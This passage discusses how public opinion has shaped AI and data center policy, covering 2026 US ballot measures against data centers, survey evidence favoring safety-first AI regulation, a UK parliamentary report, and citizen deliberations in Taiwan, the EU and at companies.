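Public opinion clearly changed policy in the local votes of 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) reports CNBC's count of 41 measures in 10 states that would restrict data centers. Voters sided against data centers in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (2026).

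Opposition to data centers had grown in both parties before the vote, while the administration was promoting their construction. This resembles a thermostatic response, in which people want less of something as they get more of it. But companies build most data centers, so people may have been reacting to the buildings rather than to government policy.

A ballot measure also avoids the problem of low salience. Someone who ranks data centers twentieth among the country's problems would never choose a senator based on that issue, but can still vote no when it is on the ballot. Officials don't have to notice the public's opinion or decide how much weight to give it. That may be why data centers produced such a clear result while AI safety, which has majority support in polls, did not.

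Campaigners put measures on the ballot where they expect support, so the results don't show that most American towns would vote the same way. The results are also weak evidence of concern about AI risk, because opponents cited electricity bills, water use and air pollution. Some people may have voted against a data center to slow AI down, but ballots don't record voters' reasons.

Investors may have responded faster than Congress. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith describe a $2.5 trillion fall in the value of technology shares in the days after the midterms, when investors seemed to expect tougher policy. Investors also had other worries, including whether AI companies could earn back their spending.

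### Britain's gap between opinion and law

Britain shows a similar gap between opinion and policy. Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, using quotas for age, gender and education. Respondents compared pairs of imaginary regulations and chose one from each. The regulations put either safety or innovation first, put either governments or companies in charge, and were either national or international. Across the seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a regulation if it put safety first. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

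British policy has mostly gone the other way. On 14 September 2026, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*. The report found that the government had focused on the growth AI could bring, although it had also taken important steps on risks to national security. The committee asked for a dedicated AI law, a new regulator and a ban on the most dangerous uses.

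Public concern may have helped start the inquiry, which the committee says began in July 2025 amid "wide public debate and concern". The report relied on more than 70 written submissions and ten hearings, mostly with experts, campaigners, companies and regulators. Ministers have two months to respond, but the report can't force them to act, and even a favorable response wouldn't itself change the law.

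One explanation comes from Soroka and Wlezien, who expect parliamentary governments to follow opinion less reliably than presidential ones because the cabinet controls what the legislature votes on. Members of Parliament who think ministers have misread the public have few ways to correct them, short of threatening to bring down the government. But the American Congress hadn't passed a law on advanced AI either, so the difference between the two systems can't explain much. Low salience is consistent with inaction in both countries, since Britons also rank the cost of living and the health service far above AI.

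Lundgren and Tallberg suggest another possibility, which is that ministers and senior officials may underestimate how much the public wants safety if they judge the national mood partly by talking to people like themselves. Most of them have a university education, a high income and a managerial or professional job. People in this group also preferred safety to innovation, but less strongly than others did.

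Among the major powers, the European Union took the approach closest to what people in the survey wanted. But the European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed and two years before the jump in concern. Lawmakers added rules for general-purpose models while they were considering the bill. As Kingdon would expect, they could respond quickly in 2023 because they already had a bill to amend, which Britain did not.

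### Thanks, replies and changed decisions

Officials can respond to a deliberation in three ways that are easy to confuse. They can thank the participants and receive the report. They can reply formally, saying which recommendations they accept and why they reject the others. Or they can make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.

It is hard to prove that a deliberation changed a government's decision, because the government may have already agreed with the recommendation it adopted. The best evidence is a public commitment before the deliberation and a different decision afterward, as in South Korea's 2017 deliberation on the Shin-Kori reactors. President Moon Jae-in had campaigned against finishing the reactors, but his government let construction resume after the participants recommended it. No deliberation on AI described so far has evidence this clear.

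In 2026, a European panel of around 150 randomly selected people from all 27 member states met for three sessions and made 23 recommendations on democratic life, with AI among the topics. The panel presented them to a vice-president of the European Commission in late November, according to the European Commission's *Commission welcomes European Citizens' Panel recommendations on Democratic Resilience*. The Commission published that announcement the next day, too soon for it to have changed any policy. The Belgian panel of 2024 finished too late to change the AI Act.

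California comes closer to a formal reply, because its new law requires yearly reports on what the state did with Engaged California's recommendations. But nobody can show that the participants changed the governor's November proposals.

Taiwan is a more likely case of public deliberation influencing policy. In 2024 its digital ministry brought several hundred randomly invited citizens together online to discuss scams and false information made with AI. A few months later the legislature passed an anti-fraud law with new duties for online platforms. The timing is consistent with influence, and the subject was narrow enough for a legislature to act on. But fraudulent advertisements had already angered many people, so Taiwan might have passed a similar law anyway.

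Companies can act on a consultation without waiting for a legislature. In 2023, Anthropic trained a model on the public's answers to one. The answers directly affected that model, but it was an experiment separate from Anthropic's standard model. The participants also hadn't gone through the briefings and expert questioning of a deliberative poll.

Outsiders would need to know Meta's earlier plans to tell whether its forum on AI glasses changed them. American participants became much more opposed to glasses that turn recording on and off automatically. If Meta later sells glasses without that feature, the forum might be the reason, or Meta might never have planned to include it. A company could settle the question by giving its plans to an independent auditor before the forum and letting the auditor publish them with the results. A government could simply announce a provisional decision before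 the first session.

Even then, some useful deliberations would have no visible effect on decisions. If participants study a minister's plan and support it, the minister learns that the plan holds up to informed criticism but makes the same decision.
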